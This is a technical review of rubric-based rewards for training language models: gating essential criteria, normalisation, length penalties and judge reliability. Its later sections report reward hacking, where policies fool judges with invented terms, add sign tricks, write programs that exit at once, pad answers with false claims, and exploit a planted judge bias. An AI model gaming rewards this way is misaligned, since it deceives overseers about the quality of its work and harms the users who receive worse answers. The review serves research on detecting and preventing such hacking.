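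The researchers' explanation of the bonus, that it strengthens learning from prompts with long rubrics, is also incomplete. All the responses in a group share the same rubric, so a bonus that depends only on the rubric's length is the same for all of them. GRPO's normalisation removes such a bonus if it is added to or multiplies every reward in the group. The bonus can affect training only if its size also depends on how many criteria a response meets.

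A clinician reviewed 56 answers from the Complexity model and rated 61% of them acceptable. Five omitted a needed referral to emergency care, and eight could cause serious or life-threatening harm if the patient followed them. The clinician didn't review answers from the other models, so it's unclear whether the higher score reflects fewer dangerous omissions.

### Discarding uninformative groups

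A developer can also keep the strict reward and look for groups in which it varies. DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, discards groups whose rewards are all the same and keeps sampling until the batch is full. This prevents the weak, noisy update that a batch of mostly zeros would produce.

The computation required depends on how rare informative groups are. In the example above, a policy that meets each criterion 80% of the time needs about 1.3 groups on average to find an informative one. At 60%, it needs about eight groups, or about 63 responses. Judging each response on all eight criteria takes about 500 verdicts. If the judge stops at each response's first failed criterion, this falls to about 155, but the policy still has to generate all 63 responses.

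*Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with DAPO and with GRPO, rewarding correct final answers. The model averaged 67.3% on six maths benchmarks with DAPO and 58.5% with GRPO. Discarding groups may not account for all of the improvement, because DAPO also makes other changes, such as allowing an update to raise a token's probability by more than GRPO does.

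Discarding groups doesn't help with prompts the policy never succeeds on. It also shifts training towards prompts of medium difficulty, and a developer who doesn't monitor the discarded prompts might not notice that the policy is failing all the hardest ones.

### Showing the policy part of the rubric

RuscaRL, another 2025 method, makes success more common by adding some of the criteria to the prompt while the policy writes its training responses. It gradually removes these criteria during training because users won't supply a rubric.

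Suppose the policy normally meets each of eight criteria 60% of the time, but showing it four of them raises its success rate on those four to 95%. The chance of meeting all eight rises to

0.95⁴ × 0.6⁴ = 0.106

With groups of eight, the share of uninformative groups then falls from 87% to 41%. Unlike discarding groups, this can produce a first success on a prompt that the policy would otherwise never get right.

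If the prompt lists the criteria during training, the policy may learn to follow them without learning to identify them itself. For example, a parent who asks about a fever may not mention warning signs, so the policy has to bring them up unprompted. The training reward can also fall when the criteria are removed from the prompt, even though the policy is improving, so a developer needs to measure progress on prompts without them.

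### Giving rarely met criteria more weight

*CompoWorld* found that training with partial credit could stall too. After supervised training on successful examples, the model already met most of the easy criteria, so its average reward was high and hard to raise further. Choosing harder tasks didn't solve this, because the model could struggle to meet even one criterion on the hardest ones.

They therefore recalculated the weights for every group. If pⱼ is the share of responses in the group that meet criterion j, its weight is

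wⱼ = λ + (1 − pⱼ)

The reward is still a weighted sum. With λ set to 0.01, a criterion that every response meets keeps a tiny weight. A criterion that no response meets gets the largest weight but doesn't help distinguish between the responses.

This formula can correct the ranking in the fever example, but only while very few responses include the warning signs. Suppose one response in a group of eight is the terse list of warning signs and the other seven are friendly pages that meet the four minor criteria. The warning-sign criterion gets a weight of 0.01 + 7/8 = 0.885, and each minor criterion gets 0.01 + 1/8 = 0.135. The terse response therefore scores 0.885 and each friendly page scores 0.54. With two terse responses and six friendly pages, each terse response scores 0.76 and each friendly page scores 1.04. Training would stop favouring the warning signs when only a quarter of responses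 included them.

The method also ignores how important a criterion is. A policy may rarely meet a criterion because the criterion is hard, but also because it is trivial, badly worded or wrong. A developer could multiply the group weights by fixed importance weights, which would keep the warning-signs criterion weighted above the others for longer.

On a separate set of tasks, *CompoWorld* reports a score of about 0.76 with the new weights and 0.67 without them after 140 training steps, apparently from one run of each. The reweighted run started at 0.63 and the other at 0.68. If both started from the same model, that difference gives some idea of the noise. Across eight public benchmarks, all the reinforcement learning together raised the average score by only 1.2 points over supervised training, and the score on one benchmark fell slightly.

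### Normalising each reward separately

When GRPO combines several rewards before comparing responses, it can lose information about how much better one response is. Suppose one of two responses fails both criteria in a rubric. GRPO gives the two responses advantages of −1 and +1 whether the other response meets one criterion (totals of 0 and 1) or both (totals of 0 and 2).

GDPO, a 2026 variant, normalises each reward within the group before adding the rewards together. If one of two responses meets one more criterion than the other, their advantages are +1 and −1. If it meets two more, they are +2 and −2, so the larger improvement has a larger effect.

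Separate normalisation also changes how much each criterion counts. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies a pass/fail criterion by 1/√(pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)), where pⱼ is the fraction of responses that meet it. This factor is 3.0 if one response in eight meets the criterion and 2.0 if half do. These weights resemble those in *CompoWorld*, except that a criterion met by seven in eight also gets 3.0. That can be useful for safety, since if only one response in eight recommends aspirin for a child, it receives a strong penalty.

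None of this helps if the system has already combined the rubric's verdicts into one all-or-nothing result, because then there is only one reward to normalise. The system has to keep the verdicts, or at least several groups of them, separate.

### Credit for individual reasoning steps

All these rewards still apply to a response as a whole, so they can be wrong for some of its parts. Xie and colleagues had a judge check each step in 1,000 maths solutions by Qwen3-8B. In solutions with a correct final answer, 18% of the steps were wrong but would have earned the same positive reward as the correct ones. In solutions with a wrong final answer, 50% of the steps were correct but would have received the same penalty as the wrong ones.

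Their method, SRaR, asks the judge for two things on each criterion: whether the response meets it and which step the verdict refers to. A verdict raises the score of that step if the criterion describes good reasoning and lowers it if the criterion describes a mistake that the response makes. The system compares each step's score with the scores of the same-numbered step in other responses. Each token then gets

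advantage = normalised reward for the final answer + normalised score of its step

If every final answer in the group is wrong, the first term is zero for the whole group. The second term can still reward a correct second step and penalise a faulty third one, so the policy can learn from a prompt it never answers correctly.

The table shows average accuracy on the six maths benchmarks. Rubrics as Rewards uses a single rubric score for the whole response.

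| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 54.6 |
| DAPO | 67.3 | 72.3 |
| Rubrics as Rewards | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| SRaR | 72.5 | 75.8 |

With the smaller model, replacing the two separate terms with one merged reward lowered the score only from 72.5 to 72.1, so most of SRaR's gain seems to come from something other than separate normalisation. Comparing step scores across responses mattered much more. Without it, accuracy fell to 56.8 and the policy began to put its whole solution into one step.

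The researchers also claim that a response can't inflate its overall advantage by gaming the rubric, because the rubric scores don't affect the average for final answers. This claim is too strong, since the formula still adds the step scores to the total. On a hard maths competition, 26.5% of SRaR's solutions got stuck in repetition, such as endless self-correction, compared with 48.1% for Rubrics as Rewards.

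SRaR also assumes that step three in one solution is comparable to step three in another. This is plausible for short maths solutions, which averaged fewer than four steps on these benchmarks, but less so for general advice. A criterion such as "says when to seek urgent care" could apply to one paragraph, but if the response leaves that advice out, there is no step to penalise. Using plain language throughout depends on the whole response, so no single step can earn the credit for it.

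## Gates on essential criteria

Gates limit the strictness of full conjunction to a few essential criteria. If there is more than one, the formula multiplies their verdicts together:

R = (product of the verdicts on the essential criteria) × Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

In the fever example, the gated score ranks the terse list of warning signs above the friendly page only because the sum includes the essential criterion's weight of 3. If the sum covered only the four minor criteria, the terse list would pass the gate but score 0 out of 4, the same as the friendly page.

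A gate makes an essential criterion affect the reward much more than its weight suggests. Suppose the policy's responses explain when to seek urgent care with probability q and independently meet each of the four minor criteria 90% of the time. The expected reward rises with q at a rate of (3 + 4 × 0.9) / 7 = 0.94, compared with 3/7 = 0.43 under the weighted sum. For each minor criterion the rate is q/7, because minor criteria earn credit only in responses that pass the gate. When q is 20%, a small increase in q therefore raises the expected reward 33 times as much as an equal increase in the probability of meeting the fluids criterion. When q is 90%, it raises the reward about seven times as much. The incentive is therefore concentrated on the essential criterion at first and shifts towards the minor criteria as q rises.

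### Why a sum can lose the main goal

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for gating. In its simplified model, a policy can earn two pass/fail rewards, a primary one such as a correct answer and an easier auxiliary one such as a short answer. The policy chooses among three kinds of response. One earns nothing, and the table shows the other two kinds' chances of earning the rewards.

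| Response aims for | Both rewards | Primary only | Auxiliary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Correctness | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |

Here η is the chance that a response satisfies both goals at once, and ρ is the chance that an attempt at a correct answer otherwise succeeds. If each reward is worth 1 and the formula adds them, aiming for brevity earns more on average by

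(1 − η)(1 − ρ)

This is positive unless η or ρ is exactly 1. By the theorem, GRPO's average update then drives the probability of aiming for brevity to 1, wherever the policy starts. In one calculation, η is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9, so a policy that aimed for correctness would be right 91% of the time. Although the policy starts out nine times as likely to aim for correctness as for brevity, it ends up aiming only for brevity and is right 10% of the time.

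The theorem covers any rule that treats the two rewards identically and scores one success higher than none. It ignores sampling noise, and it assumes that the policy picks one of three fixed behaviours and that brevity is always achievable. It doesn't cover weighted sums with unequal weights. In the same model, if the primary reward has five times the weight of the auxiliary reward, correctness earns a higher average reward than brevity as long as ρ is above 0.2. A safe weight therefore depends on how hard the problems are for the policy. In the experiments, lowering the auxiliary weight delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another.

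How far this applies to rubrics depends on η. Advice on fluids and advice on urgent care fit easily into the same answer, so η is high, and even a policy that aimed only for the easier criterion would often meet both. The danger is greater when criteria conflict, as being brief and showing all the working do.

The proposed remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating, pays the auxiliary reward only when the primary one succeeds. With two pass/fail rewards and any positive weight w, this amounts to

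R = primary × (1 + w × auxiliary)

This has the same form as the fever gate. Aiming for correctness now yields (1 − η)ρ more reward, whatever the value of w. The researchers prove that training then moves towards correctness from any starting point if ρ isn't zero.

Gating was tested on Qwen and Llama models trained on maths and programming. With a brevity reward, Qwen3-4B solved 58% of problems in at least one of four attempts under gating, and 22% when the rewards were simply added. The gated model's responses were also 44% shorter than those of a model trained only on correctness. Asked for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21, a smaller model trained on the summed rewards replied "1" in eight tokens, while the gated version worked out the correct answer, 4. Normalising each reward separately before adding them did not prevent the collapse.

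A developer still has to choose which reward to gate on. Li and colleagues train the policy briefly on each reward alone and choose the one that changes its behaviour least, since an easily exploited reward tends to cause large changes. This method led them to choose correctness in every setting they tested. It might lead to the wrong choice when the main task requires the policy to change its behaviour a lot.

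### Robust Rubric Rewards

In maths and programming, a program can check the primary reward. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, applied gates to questions about images, such as charts and geometry diagrams, where a program can check only some of the criteria. Their rubrics label each criterion "essential" or "additional" and give it a weight from 1 to 3. The reward multiplies the weighted sum by two *masks*, each of which is 0 or 1:

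R = content mask × format mask × Σ wᵢsᵢ

Scores run from 0 to 1. The content mask is 0 if the response scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion, or below 1 on two or more. A response can therefore fall partly short on one essential criterion and still keep its reward. The format mask is 0 if the response gets stuck in repetition or mixes languages.

Before applying the masks, the system stretches each criterion's scores within the group, because a copied text with one mistake and another with ten may both score above 0.9 for similarity, which hardly separates them. The stretching also makes the gate depend on the other responses. If the threshold is 0.5 and a group's scores on an essential criterion run from 0.1 to 0.4, the formula stretches them to run from 0 to 0.5, so the response that scored 0.4 just passes the gate. If the group also contains a response that scores 1, the same 0.4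 becomes 0.33 and fails. The policy can thus learn something from a group of poor responses, but passing this gate doesn't guarantee that a response meets the essential criterion.

The researchers trained Qwen3-VL-30B on three datasets and compared the method with a reward that checks only the final answer. The table shows average scores on 15 benchmarks. The model scored 73.5 before training.

| Training data | Final answer only | Robust Rubric Rewards |
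|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

For both methods, these scores come from the checkpoint that did best on the benchmarks themselves, so they are somewhat optimistic. The methods also differ in several ways, including the extra criteria, the stretching and the masks. No training run removes only the masks, so the gain of 0.8 to 1.7 points can't be attributed to the gates.

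### Gates in tests of agents

Two recent benchmarks for agents show how gated scores behave in practice, though neither study used its scores for training. Rana and Ivanov (2026), in *Anchor*, built 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in real business software. The score runs from 0 to 100. It combines the percentage of the task's rules that the agent followed (c), how close its plan came to the best possible one (o), and the percentage of record-keeping checks it passed (h):

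- If the agent broke any rule, R = 0.25c.
- If it followed every rule, R = 0.25c + 0.60o + 0.15h.

An agent that breaks one rule keeps some credit for the others, but always less than 25 points. Runs that followed every rule averaged 93.4 on closeness to the best plan, which gives them about 81 points before record-keeping. Most of the variation in the score therefore comes from the gate rather than from the quality of the plans that pass it.

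For some tasks, Rana and Ivanov added a stricter gate that sets the whole score to zero. In one type of task, the agent must repair a broken production plan with as few changes as possible. An agent that does nothing makes the fewest changes, so the score is zero if the broken plan is still in place. In another type, the agent must accept or reject customer orders according to company policy, and it scores zero if it leaves every relevant record untouched. Without these gates, inaction would have earned credit. Rana and Ivanov cite a finding that agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, an older test of customer-service agents. With the gates in place, an agent that did nothing scored zero on all 300 tasks in their own benchmark.

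Rubrics for text have the same weakness if many of their criteria require something to be absent. An empty answer to the fever question would pass the criteria against recommending aspirin and using jargon. At least one gate should therefore require the response to contain something useful.

*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tests four models on 50 simulated banking tasks. Half the tasks give all the instructions at the start, while in the other half a simulated employee supplies information and changes instructions along the way. The score is a weighted average of criteria and program checks, but failing a mandatory requirement sets it to zero.

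| Tasks | Zero score | Partial score | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All instructions at the start | 399 | 62 | 339 |
| Instructions change | 413 | 68 | 319 |

Only 8% of the 1,600 attempts earned a partial score. In the first kind of task, an attempt had to reach the right main decision and complete the required actions, which together carry 50–60% of the weight. All 399 attempts that failed either requirement scored zero, and 85% of the 401 that met both got full marks. The remaining criteria therefore made a difference to few scores, and the result was almost the same as giving credit only to attempts that passed every criterion.

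Attempts that scored zero also differed widely. In 173 attempts, the agent made the right decision but didn't complete the required actions, and these scored the same as the 212 attempts in which it did neither. All 41 attempts in which agents made payments without the required approval, or for the wrong amount, also scored zero. In one, the agent transferred $51,800 when only $43,650 was authorised. In five others, it paid $20.47 less than the approved amount. Exact amounts matter in banking, so these zeros are defensible for grading, but using the same rule in training would give the small error and the large one the same reward.

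### When the judge wrongly opens the gate

If the judge wrongly decides that the friendly page about fever mentions when to seek urgent care, the reward rises from 4/7 to 1 under the weighted sum and from 0 to 1 under the gate. Wrongly failing a perfect response on an essential criterion lowers the gated reward from 1 to 0. Errors on essential criteria therefore affect the reward most, and a policy can gain the most reward by learning what causes them.

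Yu and colleagues measured how often such errors might occur. For criteria with a definite answer, their system has a language model copy the relevant value from the response without seeing the correct value, and a program compares the two values. A judge model assesses the remaining criteria. Neither model sees the image, because a model that saw it might work out the answer itself and credit the response with it. The researchers tested this arrangement and three alternatives on ordinary responses and on 1,000 deliberately bad ones. The last three columns of the table show false passes.

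| Arrangement | Accuracy on ordinary responses | No final answer | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 95.0% | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| Image visible | 94.9% | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |
| Correct values visible | 94.6% | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
| No comparison by program | 95.3% | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |

A developer who tested only on ordinary responses would have chosen the last arrangement, although it gives more false passes on every kind of bad response. Some responses written to fool the judge replaced the answer with an invented technical term, and others presented a complicated formula and claimed it simplified to the right result. The researchers found these tricks by searching for them, so the table doesn't show how often a policy would discover them in training.

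These rates cover all criteria, not only essential ones, but they give an idea of the risk. If every response in a group of eight used such a trick and each had an 18% chance of a false pass, at least one would pass 80% of the time. If each had a 5.6% chance, at least one would still pass 37% of the time. If only one response passed, it would dominate the update, as it does under full conjunction.

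### Passing the gate without doing the work

A correct verdict can also reward a useless response. If the gate is "says when to seek urgent care", the policy could end every answer with "seek medical help if symptoms get worse". A judge applying the criterion literally would pass this, although the parent wouldn't learn which symptoms matter. This is a prediction from the formula; none of the experiments above measured it.

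There is better evidence that policies find easy ways to satisfy narrow checks. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, models learned to put a minus sign in front of the final answer to pass a check on its sign, and to write programs that exited immediately to earn a reward for speed. Those rewards were part of a sum, but the same tricks would pass a gate, so a gate on running time could do harm by encouraging programs that do nothing.

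Models may also guess at a requirement that doesn't exist. In a development run of Bank-World, Gemini considered paying a customer a single credit of $204, reasoned that "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions", and paid $121 and $83 separately. Either approach was acceptable, so the guess did no harm, but the model was choosing its actions to suit an imagined grader.

An overly cautious response can pass a gate that only forbids something. Rupawalla found agents that protected confidential information but left permitted work unfinished. These agents weren't trained on the benchmark's score, so its gates didn't cause this behaviour. But a reward with only a confidentiality gate would do little to correct it, while one that also required the permitted work would give a refusal zero reward. On the fever question, a policy might tell every parent to go to hospital. A developer could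 add a criterion against recommending emergency care for a mild fever, but the judge would then have to decide which fevers are mild.

### Cut-offs on a continuous score

Some gates apply a cut-off to a quantity, such as length or a judge's rating. A trivial difference near the cut-off then decides the whole reward, and once an answer passes, the gate does not reward further improvement. If a gate allows at most 300 words, for example, an answer of 301 words gets no reward, while one of 150 words gets no more than one of 300.

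Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, compared fixed cut-offs with a smoother method called Group Relative Reward Rescaling, or GR³. It multiplies the quality reward by a factor that shrinks as the response gets longer:

R = quality × 1 / (1 + α × length / average length in the group)

With α set to 0.33 for maths, a correct answer of average length earns a reward of 0.75, one half as long earns 0.86 and one twice as long earns 0.60. A wrong answer earns zero at any length, so the policy can't make up for a mistake by being brief. Adding a length term to the reward instead led the policy to shorten its answers rapidly and do worse on the task, at every weight tried.

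The table shows results for a small reasoning model, with average response lengths in tokens. AIME 2024 is a difficult maths competition, and MATH500 is an easier set of problems.

| Length control | AIME score | AIME length | MATH500 score | MATH500 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 12,885 | 87.2 | 5,788 |
| Cut-off at 4,000 | 32.5 | 3,419 | 86.5 | 1,438 |
| Cut-off at 8,000 | 34.8 | 6,684 | 87.6 | 2,918 |
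| GR³ | 44.0 | 8,760 | 88.7 | 2,405 |

The cut-offs did little harm on the easier problems but lowered the score on AIME, where a correct solution often has to be longer. GR³ compares each response with others to the same prompt, so it allows longer answers to harder questions. Part of its lead on AIME may come from those longer answers.

When quality is pass/fail, multiplying it by the length factor is mathematically the same as penalising length only in correct answers. The two differ when quality is a continuous score, as in chat. Li and colleagues tried applying the length penalty only when a chat response's quality exceeded a threshold. Every threshold they tested gave lower quality scores than training without length control, and responses became shorter than the untrained model's. Smooth multiplication, the method used in GR³, matched the quality of ordinary GRPO training while controlling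 length. GR³ raised Qwen3-8B's score on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard from 77.2 to 92.8 with almost no change in length, while ordinary GRPO reached 90.6 and doubled the length.

The threshold can give a worse response more reward than a better one. With a threshold of 0.5 and a penalty of 0.25, a response with quality 0.49 gets a reward of 0.49, but one with quality 0.51 gets only 0.26. A gate on an essential criterion has the opposite effect, because crossing its threshold raises the reward. The experiment is therefore only indirect evidence against thresholds on essential criteria.

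Smoothing an essential gate also brings back some of the compensation that the gate was meant to stop. If the reward is multiplied by a safety rating, an answer rated 0.5 for safety that meets every other criterion earns as much as a fully safe answer that meets half of them by weight. Smoothing may still be worthwhile when the judge is unreliable, as in the GEAR experiments, where keeping some credit after a failed condition worked better than removing it all.

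### Choosing what to gate

A criterion can serve as a gate only if the judge's verdicts on it are reliable, and how reliable they must be depends on how often the policy meets the criterion. Suppose the judge wrongly passes 5% of responses that don't meet the criterion and wrongly fails 5% of those that do.

| Responses that truly meet the criterion | Passes that are wrong | Fails that are wrong |
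|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 5% | 5% |
| 95% | 0.3% | 50% |

If only 5% of responses meet the criterion, half of those that pass the gate don't actually meet it, and 45% of groups of eight contain no pass at all. In an extreme case of this problem, all 32 attempts at one Bank-World task scored zero. A developer could first give the criterion a heavy weight in the sum, then turn it into a gate once the policy meets it more often. This suggestion follows from the arithmetic, and none of these studies tested it.

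When nearly every response meets an essential criterion, the main risk of gating on it is punishing good responses. Yu and colleagues kept only training prompts on which at least one of eight sampled responses got no credit on an essential criterion, which cut one dataset from 38,870 prompts to 9,551. But a gate against a rare and serious mistake, such as recommending aspirin for a child, is still worth keeping if the judge rarely flags the mistake in responses that don't contain it.

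The criterion must also be necessary. Yu and colleagues give a useful test in their instructions for writing rubrics. A trusted reference answer must pass every essential criterion, and any criterion it fails is either wrong or superfluous. Even necessary gates should be few, because each one adds another chance of failing a good answer by mistake, as happens when an answer must pass every criterion in the rubric.

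For the fever question, "says when to seek urgent care" and "does not recommend aspirin" are good candidates for gates, provided that the first lists the symptoms a response must mention. "Uses plain language" is a poor candidate because judges will disagree about borderline cases, and a parent can still learn from a response full of jargon when to take a sick child to hospital.

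## How policies game the judge and the rubric

A policy can raise its reward in two ways without giving better answers. It can exploit the judge, which then passes criteria that the response doesn't meet. For example, a judge might accept "keep an eye on your child" as advice on when to seek urgent care. The policy can also exploit the rubric, even if every verdict is correct. A response might name the warning signs, recommend fluids and explain the thermometer, but also make four false statements that no criterion covers. A more accurate judge would catch the vague advice but not the false statements.

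Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured these two failures separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science prompts with RubricHub rubrics. For each subject, they trained one policy with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and another with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B), keeping the other settings the same. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then graded the policies' responses with the same rubrics. The panel's verdicts never affected the reward, so the policies couldn't learn to exploit the panel's mistakes.

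### How many new passes are undeserved

A rising reward can combine real progress with judging errors. To separate them, Mahmoud and colleagues compared checkpoints 25 training steps apart. They looked only at new passes, meaning criteria that the training judge had failed at the previous checkpoint and now passed. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these passes, by weight, that every panel member rejects:

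exploitation rate = weight of new passes that the whole panel rejects / weight of all new passes

If the judge newly passes five equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects two of them, the rate is 40%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

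By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the apparent new progress was false. The panel's score for that policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the training reward kept rising. The exploitation rate rose similarly for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, so the problem isn't limited to small models.

The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy isn't learning to fool the judge, because random judging errors make up a larger share of the new passes as real improvement slows. The fall in the panel's score is stronger evidence of exploitation, and HealthBench shows the same pattern. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200 and then fell to 0.277, still above its starting score, while the one trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. Mahmoud and colleagues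 say the weak-judge run lost a quarter of its gain, but by their scores the loss was closer to a fifth.

The two judges looked more alike on an ordinary accuracy test. Against medical experts' verdicts on other models' responses, the weak judge had a macro F1 of 0.76 and the strong one 0.80, about the same as the panel members. Yet the weak judge gave about seven times as many undeserved passes during training. A developer who chose the cheaper judge because its F1 was only 0.04 lower would have seriously underestimated the risk.

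### Three kinds of judging error

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 undeserved passes from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 wrote a sentence explaining why the judge was wrong, and a smaller model sorted the sentences into categories. The examples in this table are invented.

| Error | Share | Criterion | What the judge wrongly accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met | 36.0% | Names a warning sign and says where to go | A warning sign with no advice on where to go |
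| Implied but not stated | 34.6% | Explains why aspirin is unsafe for children | "Don't give aspirin" |
| Too loose a match | 29.4% | Says a fever in a baby under three months needs urgent care | "Babies need extra attention when they're ill" |

The most common error within these categories, at 33% of all cases, was to pass a two-part criterion when the response met only one part. The judge's instructions explicitly prohibited this. Splitting such criteria in two would prevent this error, which is another reason for each criterion to check only one thing.

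The shares were similar for both judges and both subjects, and they hardly changed during training. The researchers conclude that these errors reflect general limits of judging against rubrics. However, they told GPT-5.4 to leave out the topic and describe only the logical structure of each error, which may have made errors in medicine and science look more alike than they were.

### A stopping signal that needs no judge

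Three frontier models must grade every test response to measure the exploitation rate, which is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a cheaper signal, the *self-internalization gap*. The policy writes ten responses to each of 300 test prompts while it can see the rubric. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds these same responses with and without the rubric in the prompt:

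gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average with it

Suppose the average is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, so the gap is −0.3. If the policy learns to write what the rubric requires without seeing it, the gap shrinks towards zero. If it learns tricks that work only on the judge, its ordinary responses stop becoming more like the ones it writes when it can see the rubric, and the gap levels off or widens again.

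In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and came closest to zero within 100 steps of that score's peak. The training reward peaked at or near the end of the run, so with the weak judge it couldn't be used to decide when to stop. In medical runs with three sizes of policy, stopping when the gap was closest to zero would have lost at most 0.13 points on the panel's 100-point scale, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points for stopping at the highest training reward.

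This experiment also shows that the model could already write most of the required content before training but lacked information about what the rubric covered. The untrained model met 75% of the medical criteria by weight when given the rubric, while the policy trained with the weak judge never exceeded 38% without it.

The gap doesn't reveal a bad rubric, because it shrinks as the policy follows the rubric more closely, whether or not the rubric describes a good answer. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until the end of training, even though the policy's answers had become worse by other measures.

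### Correct verdicts on worse answers

The panel compared that policy's responses with the untrained model's on 500 medical prompts. When its members used the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated the responses from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
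| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The prompt for judging without a rubric still named the first five qualities in the table and told the judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response. Training had made the answers longer and added false claims, so this instruction probably lowered the trained policy's scores. Without that guidance, the judges might have preferred the untrained model less often.

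The result was also weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. A more likely reason than the one Mahmoud and colleagues give, HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, is that the answers grew less on these prompts, to 1.7 times their original length compared with 2.8 times on the others. The rubrics can't explain the ratings, because the policy never trained on them and the judges didn't see them.

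Some of the damage came from judging errors. In medicine, one panel member's overall rating fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. The strong judge therefore prevented more than half of the decline in both fields, but the best of these policies, trained on science with the strong judge, still beat the untrained model in only 38% of comparisons.

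### Why rubrics cover omissions better than faults

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the remaining damage comes from what rubrics reward. They used a language model to classify 12,956 criteria from the 500 prompts. A *presence criterion* requires the response to include something, such as a list of symptoms, while an *absence criterion* requires it to avoid something, such as a false or invented claim.

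| Type | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
| Absence | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

The model couldn't classify the remaining 1.1% of the weight. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. A policy can often satisfy these criteria with a stock sentence about consulting a doctor. HealthBench's physicians wrote more balanced criteria, but 76.1% of the weight still rewards the presence of content.

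Omissions are easier to list than faults because a writer can turn each fact in a reference answer into a criterion. No similar document lists the faults a response might contain. A response about fever could recommend an ice bath, give the wrong dose, exaggerate the risk of a rare illness or bury good advice under repetition, and each of these can take many forms.

A general criterion such as "contains no incorrect statements" covers more faults, but the judge has to check every claim to apply it, and a response fails whether it contains one false statement or ten. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth 0.1 each, of which nine require content and one prohibits false statements. An extra paragraph would have an 80% chance of meeting one more content criterion and a 30% chance of containing an error. Adding it to an accurate response would raise the expected reward by 0.08 − 0.03 = 0.05.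 If the response already contained an error, it would have failed the accuracy criterion without the paragraph, so adding the paragraph would raise the expected reward by 0.08.

The trained policy's answers are consistent with this incentive. Their average length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Among answers to the same prompt from different stages of training, those that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The *share* of claims that were false showed no such link, so the answers seem to have gained errors mainly because they made more claims.

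This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge, and they didn't retrain a policy on a more balanced rubric. They ran each configuration only once, and the panel consists of models that may share the training judges' blind spots. Another possible explanation is the way verdicts are combined, since changing only that formula also reduced the damage in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Both explanations could be true, because adding up verdicts lets a policy offset an error by including more content.

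### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which of a judge's preferences a policy has exploited or when it started. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces CHERRL, a test environment designed to show both. It adds a fixed bonus to the judge's normal score whenever a response has one chosen feature, such as certain wording, a tone, a format or self-praise. The normal score is also recorded separately, so researchers can see when the policy starts to pursue the bonus at the expense of the task.

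They trained Qwen3-4B with four biases on each of two datasets, one for instruction following and one from HealthBench. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. Exploitation usually started sooner when the rewarded feature was already associated with good responses, probably because training on the real task made the feature more common by accident. Self-praise, which was initially associated with worse responses, was exploited last in both datasets. This pattern is only suggestive because it comes from six runs.

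Once the policy had found a bias, it usually exploited it quickly. In five of the six runs, the share of responses with the favored feature rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The exception was a strict format that the small model could produce only 66% of the time even when asked. The HealthBench policy that learned self-praise scored 36.1 on the benchmark, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias.

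Wang and colleagues then tested whether other systems could tell from the training logs when the hacking began, without access to the bonus or the normal score. Their detection agent compares early and late responses, proposes a possible trick, measures how often it appears and narrows down when it began. The best version detected all six cases, and its estimates of the starting step were off by 20 steps on average. General-purpose coding agents also found all six, but their estimates were less accurate. Two monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six, even though one of them had access to the reward. Examining steps in isolation can hide a steady increase in self-congratulating answers, because each answer may look normal on its own.

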